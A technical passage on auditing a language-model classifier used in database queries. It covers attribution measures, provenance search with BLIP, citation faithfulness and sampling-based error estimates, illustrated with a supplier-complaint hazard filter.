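The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) applied it to database rows. A row's Shapley value is the change in the query's result when that row is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the rows one at a time.

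For both C and D, the suspension appears when the third judgment is added. Each of C's judgments comes third in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Each of D's comes third in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its value is 1/5. The values for each supplier add up to 1, which represents the whole suspension.

| Result | "Yes" judgments | Number needed | Responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
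|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, listed | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, listed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, suspended | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D, suspended | 5 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| A supplier under a rule of ten | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 |

The last line shows why the Shapley value is a poor guide to which judgments to review. One mistake among those ten judgments would overturn the suspension, while D's suspension would stand even after two mistakes. Yet D's judgments have higher Shapley values, because the credit for D's suspension is divided among fewer rows.

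Livshits and colleagues make the opposite criticism, using an example about routes through a network. The same arithmetic applies to a company that suspends a supplier for one injury, two fires or three cases of overheating. Suppose a supplier has exactly one injury, two fires and three cases of overheating. All six judgments have a responsibility of 1/3. Livshits and colleagues consider such a tie counter-intuitive, because the injury report alone is enough for a suspension. The Shapley values are 35/60 for the injury, 8/60 for each fire and 3/60 for each case of overheating. These values explain the suspension better to the supplier. But the tie is correct for a reviewer, because overturning the suspension takes at least three reversals, whichever judgment the reviewer starts with.

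The Shapley value is also more useful than responsibility for totals, where rows contribute different amounts, because there is no obvious way to capture those differences with responsibility. In another example from the same paper, four researchers have 40 citations between them. Alice's and Cathy's papers have 20 citations each in total, but Cathy wrote one of hers with two colleagues. Alice's Shapley value is 20, Cathy's is about 14.7, and the two colleagues get about 2.7 each.

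An auditor can also treat the version token v, which stands for the model, prompt and settings, as open to question. For D, v then has a Shapley value of 1/2 and each judgment has 1/10. The responsibility of v is 1 for every supplier, since every suspension depends on it. The prompt's wording is therefore worth checking before anyone reads individual complaints.

A third measure, the Banzhaf value, can be misleading here. It is the chance that a row is decisive if every other row is present with probability 1/2. It puts D first, because the value is 0.375 for each of D's judgments and 0.25 for each of C's. *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Banzhaf value equals the rate at which the result's probability changes as one row's probability changes. An auditor can replace 1/2 with realistic probabilities in the same calculation.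 If each "yes" is right with probability 0.80, independently of the others, the chance of being decisive is 0.64 for each of C's judgments and 0.15 for each of D's, which puts C first.

### What the measures cost to compute

For the rule of three, both measures take only a count and a division. More complicated queries can be much harder.

Meliou and colleagues proved that, for queries that use each table at most once, responsibility is either fairly quick to compute or NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The quick cases include queries whose tables form a chain, such as shipments to complaints to judgments. The method for chains treats rows as pipes and finds the smallest set of pipes to cut to stop all the flow. Joining just three tables in a ring makes the problem NP-hard. For missing results, responsibility is always quick to compute. *A Unified Approach for Resilience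 and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming* (2022) turns the search into a standard optimisation problem, so existing solvers can work on the hard cases.

Exact Shapley values are harder still to compute. Livshits and colleagues found a quick method for some queries without aggregates, and proved that the rest are as hard as calculating exact probabilities. One of the smallest hard queries uses a table of who supplies what to check whether any supplier on one list supplies a product on another. For aggregates, Standke and Kimelfeld (2025), in *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries*, found that exact values are quick to compute for the widest range of queries with counts and sums, for fewer with minimums and maximums, and for even fewer with averages and medians.

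Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The first is to calculate a value only once for interchangeable rows, such as D's five judgments, because they all have the same value. Abramovich and colleagues combined this with a way of computing every row's value in one pass, which made their Banzhaf calculations up to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones on queries without aggregates. The second shortcut is to estimate a row's value by shuffling the rows many times and counting how often that row is decisive. About 18,400 shuffles give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value at least 95% of the time, however many rows there are.

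### Starting from a result that looks wrong

Sometimes a reviewer already has a reason to doubt a result. For example, a buyer who has visited Northgate's factory might say that its hazard count is too high. Wu and colleagues built Rain to work from such remarks. They call these remarks complaints, but "objections" avoids confusion with what the customers wrote. The user can object that a number should be higher, lower or equal to some value, or that a row shouldn't be there.

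Rain estimates how much deleting each training example would help satisfy the objection, without retraining the model for each one. In the experiments, it deleted the ten highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and repeated the process.

Wu and colleagues tested this by corrupting training labels and measuring how well each method ranked the corrupted examples. A perfect ranking scores 1. In one test, a model decided whether two database entries described the same publication, and half of the "match" labels in its training data were wrong. Given a single objection to the total number of matches, Rain's better method scored 0.99. Ranking examples by how badly the model fitted them scored 0.35, because the model had learned the wrong labels and so fitted those examples well. Rain scored lower on spam filtering. It scored 0.40 when a crude rule had labelled every training email containing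 "deal" as spam, and 0.12 when the rule used "http" instead.

Another test compared how much work users had to do. When a tenth of the handwritten 1s were labelled as 7s, a single objection to the total number of 1s gave a score of nearly 1, while pointing out individual mistakes took more than 200 corrections to reach 0.87. The user didn't have to give the right total, but did have to say correctly whether the total was too high or too low.

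A company using a closed language model can trace an objection only as far as the model's judgments, because it has neither the training examples nor access to the model's internal numbers. If the buyer says the count is too high, reviewers would check Northgate's three "yes" answers, or its "no" answers if the buyer says the count is too low. Combining objections can also narrow the search. Wu and colleagues corrupted income labels for men in their forties, and Rain found the corrupted labels more easily from two objections, one about men and one about people in their forties, than from either alone. Similarly, if the counts for one supplier and one type of product both look too high, reviewers could start with the complaints that belong to both.

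If the prompt contains worked examples, the company can also run a small version of Rain's experiment by leaving out one example at a time and asking the model about the disputed complaints again.

### Where an error starts and where to repair it

When a pipeline runs several model calls in sequence, an error in the final answer may come from an earlier call. Suppose one model mistranslates "warm" as "burning" in a complaint, and a second model correctly judges that the translation describes a hazard. The second model's answer is wrong for the original complaint because of the translation error.

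Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, gives a simple way to record this. In the pipeline, one model proposes an answer, a second works on it and a third reviews it. A later step "repairs" an answer if it changes it from wrong to right, and "harms" it if it does the reverse. If the final answer is wrong, the error's origin is the earliest step whose mistake no later step repaired. Barrak used multiple-choice questions, where the right answer was known and every step gave a single letter. With complaints, a person would have to check each step's output.

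The best place to repair an error may not be where it starts. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied an online shop's customer service system, in which four model calls rewrite the customer's request, plan a response, choose a software tool and write the reply. On 500 tasks, they replaced each step's output in turn with a stronger model's answer and measured how much a failure score fell. Replacing the choice of tool lowered the score most, so they identified that step as the bottleneck.

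They then tried to correct each step by adding five examples of its past mistakes, with the right answers, to its prompt. The table shows the change in the failure score on 111 new tasks, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Model running the system | Examples added to the tool-choice step | Examples added to the rewriting step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.683 | −0.659 |
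| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

The tool-choice step was the bottleneck, but it was also the worst place for this kind of correction. When Yoon and Kim replaced its answer with the right one, the score fell by about 2 points for both models they tested this way. Rewording its instructions or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference. The difference between correcting this step and correcting the rewriting step was statistically significant for the first two models, though the improvement from correcting the rewriting step wasn't significant on its own.

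Yoon and Kim suggest that later steps had adapted to the tool-choice step's usual mistakes, so changing its behaviour disrupted them. The evidence is thin because it rests on a pattern across three models. Five extreme examples may instead have made the tool-choice step overcorrect. The repair tests also covered only one shop, one arrangement of steps and the first action in each conversation, and another language model scored the results.

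Still, the result is a good reason to separate two kinds of correction. Changing the stored answer for complaint 4417 affects only that complaint and the results that depend on it. Adding the kettle to the prompt as an example could change the answers for thousands of other complaints, so before using the new prompt, the company should test it on complaints that people have already checked.

### A rule for what to read first

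Responsibility can't tell a reviewer which of Northgate's three complaints to read first, because all three have a responsibility of 1. Two are about frayed cables and one is about a warm kettle, so the reviewer should obviously start with the kettle. The review order therefore has to take account of how doubtful each judgment is, and also of how much harm a wrong decision would do:

$$\text{priority} = \text{responsibility}\times\text{chance the judgment is wrong}\times\text{cost of a wrong decision}.$$

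Suppose that wrongly suspending a supplier costs €20,000, and that failing to suspend a dangerous one costs €200,000. Supplier F has two hazard complaints, and the model gave a third complaint, about a smoking heater, a probability of 0.30 and so answered "no". If the model's probabilities are accurate, the priorities are as follows:

| Judgment | Responsibility | Chance it is wrong | Cost | Priority |
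|---|---|---|---|---|
| F's smoking heater, "no" at 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | €200,000 | 60,000 |
| Northgate's kettle, "yes" at 0.56 | 1 | 0.44 | €20,000 | 8,800 |
| D's most doubtful complaint, "yes" at 0.60 | 1/3 | 0.40 | €20,000 | 2,667 |
| One of Northgate's frayed cables, "yes" at 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | €20,000 | 400 |

The numbers are useful only for ranking judgments. They aren't expected losses, because responsibility isn't a probability. The top-ranked judgment is a "no", so it doesn't appear on the dashboard.

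The company should recalculate the list after each check. If the reviewer decides the kettle is harmless, Northgate drops to two hazard complaints and its suspension ends, so the reviewer doesn't need to read about the cables. For D, the reviewer can stop after confirming three hazards, because the other two judgments can no longer change the decision. If 40 suppliers have exactly three hazard complaints, reading all 120 complaints would take four hours.

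This order will miss mistakes that the model makes confidently. If the model gives every complaint that mentions heat a probability of 0.97, all of those judgments will be near the bottom of the list, even if half of them are wrong. Rain's experiments showed a similar weakness in rankings based on how well a model fits its own training examples. The company therefore also needs people to check an audit sample, a set of complaints chosen at random regardless of the model's confidence.

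The company should keep the two sets of results separate and use only the random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong across all 10,000 complaints. If reviewers find that 60 of the 150 highest-priority judgments are wrong, that 40% error rate applies only to those judgments, which were chosen partly because they were doubtful.

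## Finding the passage that produced a judgment

The kettle complaint is one sentence long, but other complaints come with a long email exchange and a repair report, and the reviewer has to work out which part led to the "yes". The provenance polynomial doesn't show this, because it traces the answer only as far as the model call. Lin and colleagues built a program called BLIP that finds a passage sufficient for a single answer. One intended use is on police records, from which journalists extract the names of officers who used force. The project covers more than 3,500 cases, and the example file is 35 pages long.

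BLIP treats the model as a black box. It sends parts of the text to the model with the original question and compares each answer with the original answer, so it works with any model that a program can call.

### Verifiable, minimal and strictly minimal

Let T be the full text, Q the question and A the answer that the model L gives, so that L(T, Q) = A. A passage P is any selection of sentences from T in their original order. The sentences don't have to be next to each other. Lin and colleagues define three grades of provenance, each stricter than the one before:

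| Grade | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | L(P, Q) ≡ A | The model gives the same answer when it reads only P |
| Minimal | Also L(P∖{s}, Q) ≢ A for every sentence s in P | Removing any one sentence changes the answer |
| Strictly minimal | Also L(P′, Q) ≢ A for every smaller selection P′ from P | No part of P gives the answer by itself |

The sign ≡ means that the answers are identical or, for free text, that another model judges them equivalent.

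A passage can be minimal without being strictly minimal. Suppose a text has four sentences, and only three selections reproduce the answer: the full text, sentence 1 alone, and sentences 1, 2 and 3 together. The set of three sentences is minimal because removing any one of them changes the answer, but it is not strictly minimal because sentence 1 alone is enough. BLIP guarantees a minimal passage for every question, but not always a strictly minimal one.

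Trying every selection of sentences would find the smallest one, but nine sentences have 511 possible selections and 20 have over a million. Programmers face the same problem when they look for the smallest input that crashes a program. Their method, delta debugging, also stops when it can't remove any single part. *DD-CAM* (2026), which applies delta debugging to image recognition, notes that finding the smallest set is NP-hard.

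### A complaint of nine sentences

Suppose the model answered "yes" to the hazard question about this complaint:

1. I bought this pressure cooker in March.
2. Delivery took three weeks.
3. The courier left it in the rain.
4. On Sunday the lid came off in my hand.
5. I had been making soup.
6. The recipe was my grandmother's.
7. The pot was still at full pressure.
8. Your phone line kept me waiting for 40 minutes.
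9. I would like a refund.

Sentence 4 describes a broken lid and sentence 7 describes what pressure cookers normally do, but together they describe something that could scald a person.

BLIP first divides the text into blocks, normally 20 of equal size. Three blocks of three sentences are enough here. It ranks the blocks by how close their meaning is to the question and answer combined, using embeddings. (A cheap language model can do the ranking instead.) Suppose it puts sentences 4 to 6 first, 7 to 9 second and 1 to 3 last. BLIP adds blocks in that order until the model says "yes", then tries to delete sentences one at a time, starting from the end:

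| Test | Sentences sent | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | No | Add the second block |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Yes | Start deleting |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | Delete 9 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Yes | Delete 8 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | No | Keep 7 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 7 | Yes | Delete 6 |
| 7 | 4, 7 | Yes | Delete 5 |
| 8 | 7 | No | Keep 4 |

BLIP then goes through the remaining sentences again, because a sentence it had to keep earlier may be removable now that others are gone. Here the second pass tests sentence 4 alone and sentence 7 alone, gets "no" both times and stops. The result is "On Sunday the lid came off in my hand. The pot was still at full pressure."

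Deleting backwards from the end of the prompt saves money because it leaves the beginning unchanged from one test to the next, and providers charge less for a beginning that the model has just processed. The discount was half for GPT-4o mini and three quarters for Gemini 2 Flash.

Longer texts need bigger steps. If the best eight or so of the 20 blocks don't reproduce the answer, BLIP switches to a binary search for the number of blocks it needs. When more than about ten sentences remain, it tries deleting one, then two, then four at a time, and goes back to one whenever the answer changes.

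### Could a shorter passage be hiding inside?

Whether a minimal passage is also strictly minimal depends on how adding sentences back affects the answer. A task is strongly monotonic if adding sentences to a passage that reproduces the answer never changes the answer. It is weakly monotonic if every such passage can be restored to the full text by adding sentences one at a time, in at least one order, without changing the answer at any step.

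If a smaller selection P′ within the passage P that BLIP returns also gave the answer, the missing sentences could be added to P′ one at a time, in an order that preserves the answer at every step, until P was complete. Just before the last step, the passage would be P with one sentence missing, and it would still give the answer. But BLIP has already tested P without each of its sentences, and the answer changed every time. So P′ can't exist, and P is strictly minimal.

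Lin and colleagues state this as a theorem about weakly monotonic tasks, but their definition is slightly too loose for the theorem to hold. It requires a route from P′ to the full text, but that route may bypass P. For example, in a text of four sentences, the answer might hold only for {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. Each of these selections has a route to the full text, so the task is weakly monotonic. If BLIP deletes from the end, it removes sentence 4 and then gets stuck at {1, 2, 3}, although sentence 1 is enough. The theorem does hold if the definition also requires a route between any two nested passages that work. Strong monotonicity guarantees such a route.

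| Model | Larger passages that kept the answer | Questions with a route to the full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 88.0% | 96.7% |

The middle column, which Lin and colleagues present as the share of strongly monotonic tasks, overstates that share. For each question, they took one minimal passage, tried 100 random larger passages that contained it, and averaged the share that kept the answer. A single failure among the 100 shows that a task isn't strongly monotonic, so the true share can't be higher than these figures and is probably lower. The right-hand column is also based on only one minimal passage per question. Even so, both columns suggest that BLIP rarely gets stuck on a long passage.

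### How BLIP performed

The main tests used five collections of 500 questions, each about a different document. For comparison, Lin and colleagues asked models to list the sentences behind their answers, and separately retrieved the 10% of each text closest in meaning to the question. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer from those sentences alone.

| Documents | Average tokens | GPT-4o's own list reproduced the answer | Retrieved tenth reproduced the answer | Size of BLIP's passage | Cost of BLIP relative to the original call |
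|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 8,972 | 65% | 78% | 3.3% of the text | 1.3 |
| Wikipedia, long | 7,957 | 77% | 69% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Wikipedia, short | 1,233 | 79% | 55% | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| Contracts | 9,964 | 71% | 62% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Medical research | 891 | 76% | 49% | 11.3% | 1.2 |

Averaged over the five collections, the models' own lists reproduced the answer in about 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. BLIP's passages always reproduced it, by design, because BLIP deletes text only after checking that the answer holds without it. The comparison is therefore between checked passages and unchecked ones.

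BLIP's savings are the more surprising result. Deleting one sentence at a time from a full scientific paper took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question, while BLIP took 4 to 10 seconds per question, excluding the time to prepare the embeddings. Short texts leave less room for savings. In the pressure cooker example, the search sends 29 sentences in all, about three times the length of the complaint, and repeats the instructions ten times. A person could read the complaint faster, so the company should use BLIP only for long texts that are already high on the review list.

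Two further tests used tables where the rows needed for a correct answer were known in advance. BLIP's selection always included those rows, and matched them exactly for 96% to 100% of the questions. Lin and colleagues also asked eight people to rate the usefulness of passages from four documents. BLIP's passages averaged 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for retrieved text.

The models in these tests date from 2024. The paper uses GPT-5 only to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For newer models, the closest evidence is about passages that the models themselves quote.

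### Quotations that models choose themselves

The easiest method is to ask the model for its source, and some warehouse functions offer this. Snowflake's *AI_EXTRACT* describes a function that pulls values out of documents and can return citations if the user turns them on. Microsoft's *ai_extract function* describes a similar option in Databricks.

Recent models are good at copying quotations exactly but less good at choosing enough text. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions about medical guidelines and asked for an exact quotation after every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better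 quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the sections usually contained the evidence and the model had quoted too little of it.

This test uses another model in place of a reader to judge whether a quotation is convincing, while BLIP measures whether the passage reproduces the answer. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) also tested whether quotations would convince a reader. Among correct answers with an exact quotation, the quotation established the answer in 90% of cases for a Gemini model and 48% for a Llama model. The paper leaves asking the question again with only the quotation to future work.

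A quotation can also support an answer without having helped produce it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about the actor. They then copied four words of that answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage. Across three collections of Wikipedia questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%), compared with 3% on web pages.

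The experiment is a little unfair, since the altered passage did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". Still, the original article was a much better source and was available both times. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of another small model and found that its citations relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

Larger models may be better at explaining their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to change a text just enough to reverse their own classification of it. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked for the smallest possible change typically changed too little to reverse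 the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, argues that models' explanations do help an observer predict the models' answers to related questions.

An auditor can check a quotation without settling this dispute. In one call, the company can send the model only the quotation and the original question. If the answer stays the same, the quotation is verifiable provenance, and BLIP's deletion phase can shorten it. If the answer changes, BLIP can search the full text. Based on the 2024 figures, the quotation would pass this check in roughly two out of three cases.

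### Sufficient for the model

One version of a model gives the same answer when it reads only the passage BLIP returns, but that passage may not be enough for a person. In the study with eight readers, one passage from a police file listed "reporting officer – John Smith" as the involved officer under the heading "Use of force details". The model took this to mean that Smith had used force, but readers couldn't tell whether he had used it or only reported it.

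The passage also doesn't show how the model used the full text. Suppose a customer writes, "The plug sparked. That was my old toaster, though. Yours has a sharp edge that cut my hand." The right answer is "yes", because of the sharp edge. BLIP could return "The plug sparked", which sounds like a hazard without the next sentence, even if it had no effect on the model's answer when the model was given the whole complaint. A reviewer who saw only that passage would accept a correct judgment for the wrong reason.

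The reverse test, in which we delete the passage and ask the model about the remaining text, helps here. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this comprehensiveness and BLIP's kind of test sufficiency. The toaster complaint still gets a "yes" without the sentence about the plug, so the model didn't need that sentence. If we delete sentences 4 and 7 from the pressure cooker complaint, it should get a "no". Both tests are limited because cutting sentences can remove useful context or leave an unusual text that the model handles differently.

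BLIP can also look for several passages. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a paper was published. Two passages give the paper's own date, and a third gives the same year for a different paper in the reference list. All three reproduce the answer, and only a person can tell which ones support it. Looking for up to five passages raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question. The extra cost is worthwhile before overturning a "yes" on a hazard complaint, since the complaint may contain a better reason than the first one BLIP found.

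Some questions have no useful passage. If a text contains the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the question asks for their average, the answer is 3, and the number 3 alone is a minimal passage because its average is also 3. But if BLIP started with all five numbers and deleted one at a time, it could remove only the 3 without changing the average, so it would end with 1, 2, 4 and 5. Both passages are minimal, but they have no number in common. Lin and colleagues call such provenance unstable. This happens with averages, negation, and conditions on counts, such as finding the officers whom a file mentions at most three times. For that question, a minimal passage might include only one of an officer's three mentions, which doesn't show that the file has no more than three.

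They call provenance spurious when the question is suitable but the model misjudges part of the text during the search. For instance, it might fail to recognise a good passage, so BLIP finds a worse one. They also exclude two cases in which no passage could be right, because the question is ambiguous or the model's answer to the full text is wrong. An auditor is looking for wrong answers, though, and a passage can expose one quickly. If the passage behind a "yes" is "This blender is fire", the reviewer can see that the model mistook praise for a hazard.

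A "no" from the hazard filter is a kind of negation, since it means that nothing in the complaint reports a hazard. If the filter wrongly answers "no" to a complaint about a smoking toaster, BLIP could return "I would like a refund" as the passage behind that answer, because that sentence would get a "no" by itself. Like the provenance polynomial, BLIP is much better at explaining why a complaint is in `hazards` than why it is missing.

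A passage that reproduces an answer can be nonsense. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes deleting words from a text for as long as the model's answer stayed the same, which often left one or two words that meant nothing to people. BLIP's whole sentences are easier to read, but they could still reproduce a "yes" merely because the model returns "yes" for almost any short text. The auditor can check this by sending the model several random selections of the same length from the same complaint. If most of them also get a "yes", the passage explains very little.

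### Matching text without calling the model again

Another approach looks for the part of the input that most resembles the output. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for AI agents, whose inputs include a user's request, web pages and the results of earlier steps. The system runs alongside the agent and makes no further calls to the language model, but it needs a smaller embedding model.

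For each sentence the agent writes, LMLineage finds the best-matching stretch of words in each input document. A stretch scores higher if its words are close in meaning to those of the sentence, and longer stretches get a bonus. The system then compares the sentence with the best stretch from each document and picks the closest. It uses the similarity as a confidence value and attributes the rest to the model's own knowledge. For example, it might attribute 72% of a sentence to the user's request and 28% to the model.

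On ten questions in Chinese, LMLineage identified the right type of source (the request, a web page or the model) for 79%, 72% and 66% of the sentences that three models wrote. The test covered only 63 to 70 sentences per model. The developers scored them against labels they had made for a fourth model's answers to the same questions, which probably adds some noise. The percentages LMLineage attaches to each source are less reliable. For the two models the developers checked, its confidence in the source type differed from its accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average.

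Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence was only 41% to 57% accurate. A web page had thousands of sentences and the user's request had two or three, so the page was far more likely to contain a close match by chance. Searching a long email exchange for the sentence closest to a model's explanation has the same problem.

Similarity doesn't test whether the matching text affected the answer. "The lid came off" and "the lid never came off" may get nearly the same similarity score because they share most of their words, but deleting either could reverse the model's judgment. The method also needs an output with content to match. It could look for the source of a sentence explaining why the pressure cooker is dangerous, but a bare "yes" doesn't resemble any part of the complaint.

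## Measuring how often judgments are wrong, and for whom

BLIP can find the sentence that made the model call the kettle a hazard, and the provenance polynomial shows that Northgate's suspension depends on that answer. Neither can establish whether the kettle is dangerous, so a person has to read the complaint to judge that. People have to read a random sample of complaints to estimate how often the model is wrong.

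### Drawing and checking the sample

A random sample of 600 from all 10,000 complaints would contain only about 72 "yes" judgments, because "no" answers are more than seven times as common. The auditor can learn more about the "yes" judgments by drawing 300 of each kind:

```sql
(SELECT judgment_id, 300.0 / 1200 AS chance
 FROM judgments
 WHERE query_id = 'q-5521' AND parsed_answer = TRUE
 ORDER BY RANDOM() LIMIT 300)
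UNION ALL
(SELECT judgment_id, 300.0 / 8800 AS chance
 FROM judgments
 WHERE query_id = 'q-5521' AND parsed_answer = FALSE
 ORDER BY RANDOM() LIMIT 300);
```

The auditor saves the result as a table. Its `chance` column holds each judgment's probability of selection, 1 in 4 for a "yes" and about 1 in 29 for a "no". The auditor needs these probabilities for later calculations. If some calls failed, the auditor must sample the complaints from those calls separately.

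Reviewers then answer the hazard question for all 600 complaints, which takes 20 hours at two minutes each. They work from a written definition of a hazard. They see the two kinds of complaint shuffled together, without the model's answers, because a reviewer who sees a "yes" may look for reasons to agree with it.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter most among the "no" judgments, where real errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly see a hazard in 1% of harmless complaints, they will record about three model errors in that half of the sample that aren't real. The company would then conclude that the model had missed about 88 hazards that don't exist. A second person should therefore read every complaint on which the reviewer and the model disagree, and some on which they agree. Rereading only the disagreements would miss any cases where both are wrong, which make the model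 look more accurate than it is.

Suppose the reviewers find that 240 of the 300 "yes" judgments are right and 9 of the 300 "no" judgments are wrong:

| Model's answer | Judgments | Checked | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in total | Estimated real hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,200 | 300 | 60 | 240 | 960 |
| No | 8,800 | 300 | 9 | 264 | 264 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 69 | 504 | 1,224 |

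The 95% interval for the number of real hazards is

$$1{,}224 \pm 1.96\sqrt{1{,}200^2\cdot\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{300}+8{,}800^2\cdot\frac{0.03\times 0.97}{300}} \approx 1{,}224 \pm 178,$$

or about 1,046 to 1,402. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true number.

The dashboard's total of 1,200 is only 24 below the estimate, even though about 504 of the judgments behind it are wrong. The 240 false "yes" answers nearly cancel the 264 false "no" answers in the total. They don't cancel for individual suppliers, because missing hazards at one supplier doesn't correct the false "yes" answers that led to another's suspension.

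About 95% of all the judgments are right, but most of those are easy "no" answers. Precision, the share of "yes" judgments that are right, is 80%. Recall, the share of real hazards that the model found, is 960 out of 1,224, or 78%.

About nine tenths of the uncertainty in the total comes from the "no" sample, because each wrong "no" in it represents about 29 in the table. With only nine such errors, the usual formula is somewhat rough. Wilson's formula, which suits rare events better, gives a range of about 140 to 493 missed hazards.

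*PROBE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard rule for dividing checks between groups, Neyman allocation, which assigns them in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Splitting the 600 checks this way, into 145 "yes" checks and 455 "no" checks, would narrow the interval for the total from ±178 to about ±159. But it would widen the interval for precision from ±4.5 percentage points to ±6.5, so an even split is reasonable for a company that suspends suppliers based on "yes" judgments.

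*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts check 5% to 10% of a collection, and 600 complaints is 6%. This rule of thumb doesn't scale well, because the accuracy of an estimated percentage depends mainly on how many rows people check, not on their share of the table. For a million complaints, 5% would be 50,000 checks, far more than most audits need.

### Precision by language

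Of the 300 "yes" judgments in the sample, 250 were about complaints in English and 50 about complaints in Spanish:

| Language | Checked | Right | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 250 | 215 | 86% | 82% to 90% |
| Spanish | 50 | 25 | 50% | 36% to 64% |
| Both | 300 | 240 | 80% | 75% to 85% |

The problem doesn't show in the overall 80% because five sixths of the sample is in English. The English and Spanish intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the Spanish figure is very uncertain, and halving the width of its interval would take four times as many checks, or 200. The whole table contains only about that many Spanish "yes" judgments, so reviewers could read the remaining 150 or so in five hours and replace the estimate with an exact figure.

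The difference is much larger for suspensions. If errors are independent and a supplier has exactly three complaints judged to be hazards, the probability that all three judgments are correct is 0.86³ (64%) for complaints in English and 0.50³ (12.5%) for complaints in Spanish. The earlier calculation for supplier C, which used 0.80 for every judgment, gave 51%. An auditor should therefore use each group's own precision in the provenance formulas.

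Precision can be lower in Spanish even if the model reads both languages equally well. Suppose that in each language it finds 80% of real hazards and wrongly answers "yes" to 3% of harmless complaints. If 15% of English complaints and 4% of Spanish ones report hazards, precision will be 82% in English and 53% in Spanish, because there are fewer real hazards to find in the Spanish complaints. To tell whether poor reading or rarer hazards explain the gap, the auditor also has to estimate how often the model answers "yes" to harmless complaints in each language, using both halves of the sample. Whatever the cause, about half of the Spanish hazard reports that count against suppliers are false.

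The nine wrong "no" judgments are too few to compare languages. If 50 of the 300 "no" complaints were in Spanish and the model missed hazards equally often in both languages, about 18% of samples would still have three or more of the nine errors in Spanish complaints.

### Choosing groups, and finding them when the column is missing

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) compares models' labels with experts' labels to test whether the errors are random. An auditor can do the same by checking whether errors are more common for some kinds of complaint. Useful groups include people whom a mistake would harm and texts the model might handle badly, such as translated, very short or very long complaints. Grouping by language, product type or sales region is more practical here than grouping by supplier, because most suppliers have too few complaints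 in the sample.

The auditor should choose which groups to compare before seeing the errors. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. If an unexpected group stands out, the auditor can draw a fresh sample from that group to test whether the difference is real.

The table often has no column for the group. Software can identify a complaint's language from its text, and a join to the customer table may supply the region. Reviewers can also record an attribute as they read, which requires 600 entries instead of 10,000.

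Guessing a customer's group from other information usually makes differences between groups look smaller. For example, suppose the company guesses the language of a complaint from the customer's country, and a fifth of the complaints it classes as Spanish are in English. Precision for Spanish complaints would appear to be 57% instead of 50%. Guessing is also a poor choice for sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, because the guesses would be new personal data that might be wrong.

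With paired texts, the company doesn't need the attribute. It can have a professional translate 100 English complaints into Spanish, run both versions through the filter and count the answers that change. This isolates the effect of language, because each pair describes the same event. It doesn't measure the error rate for complaints originally written in Spanish, whose writers may describe hazards differently from a translator.

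### Correcting an estimate with a small checked sample

The audit can improve a statistic as well as test it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For an average, such as the share of complaints that report hazards, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j)-y_j\bigr).$$

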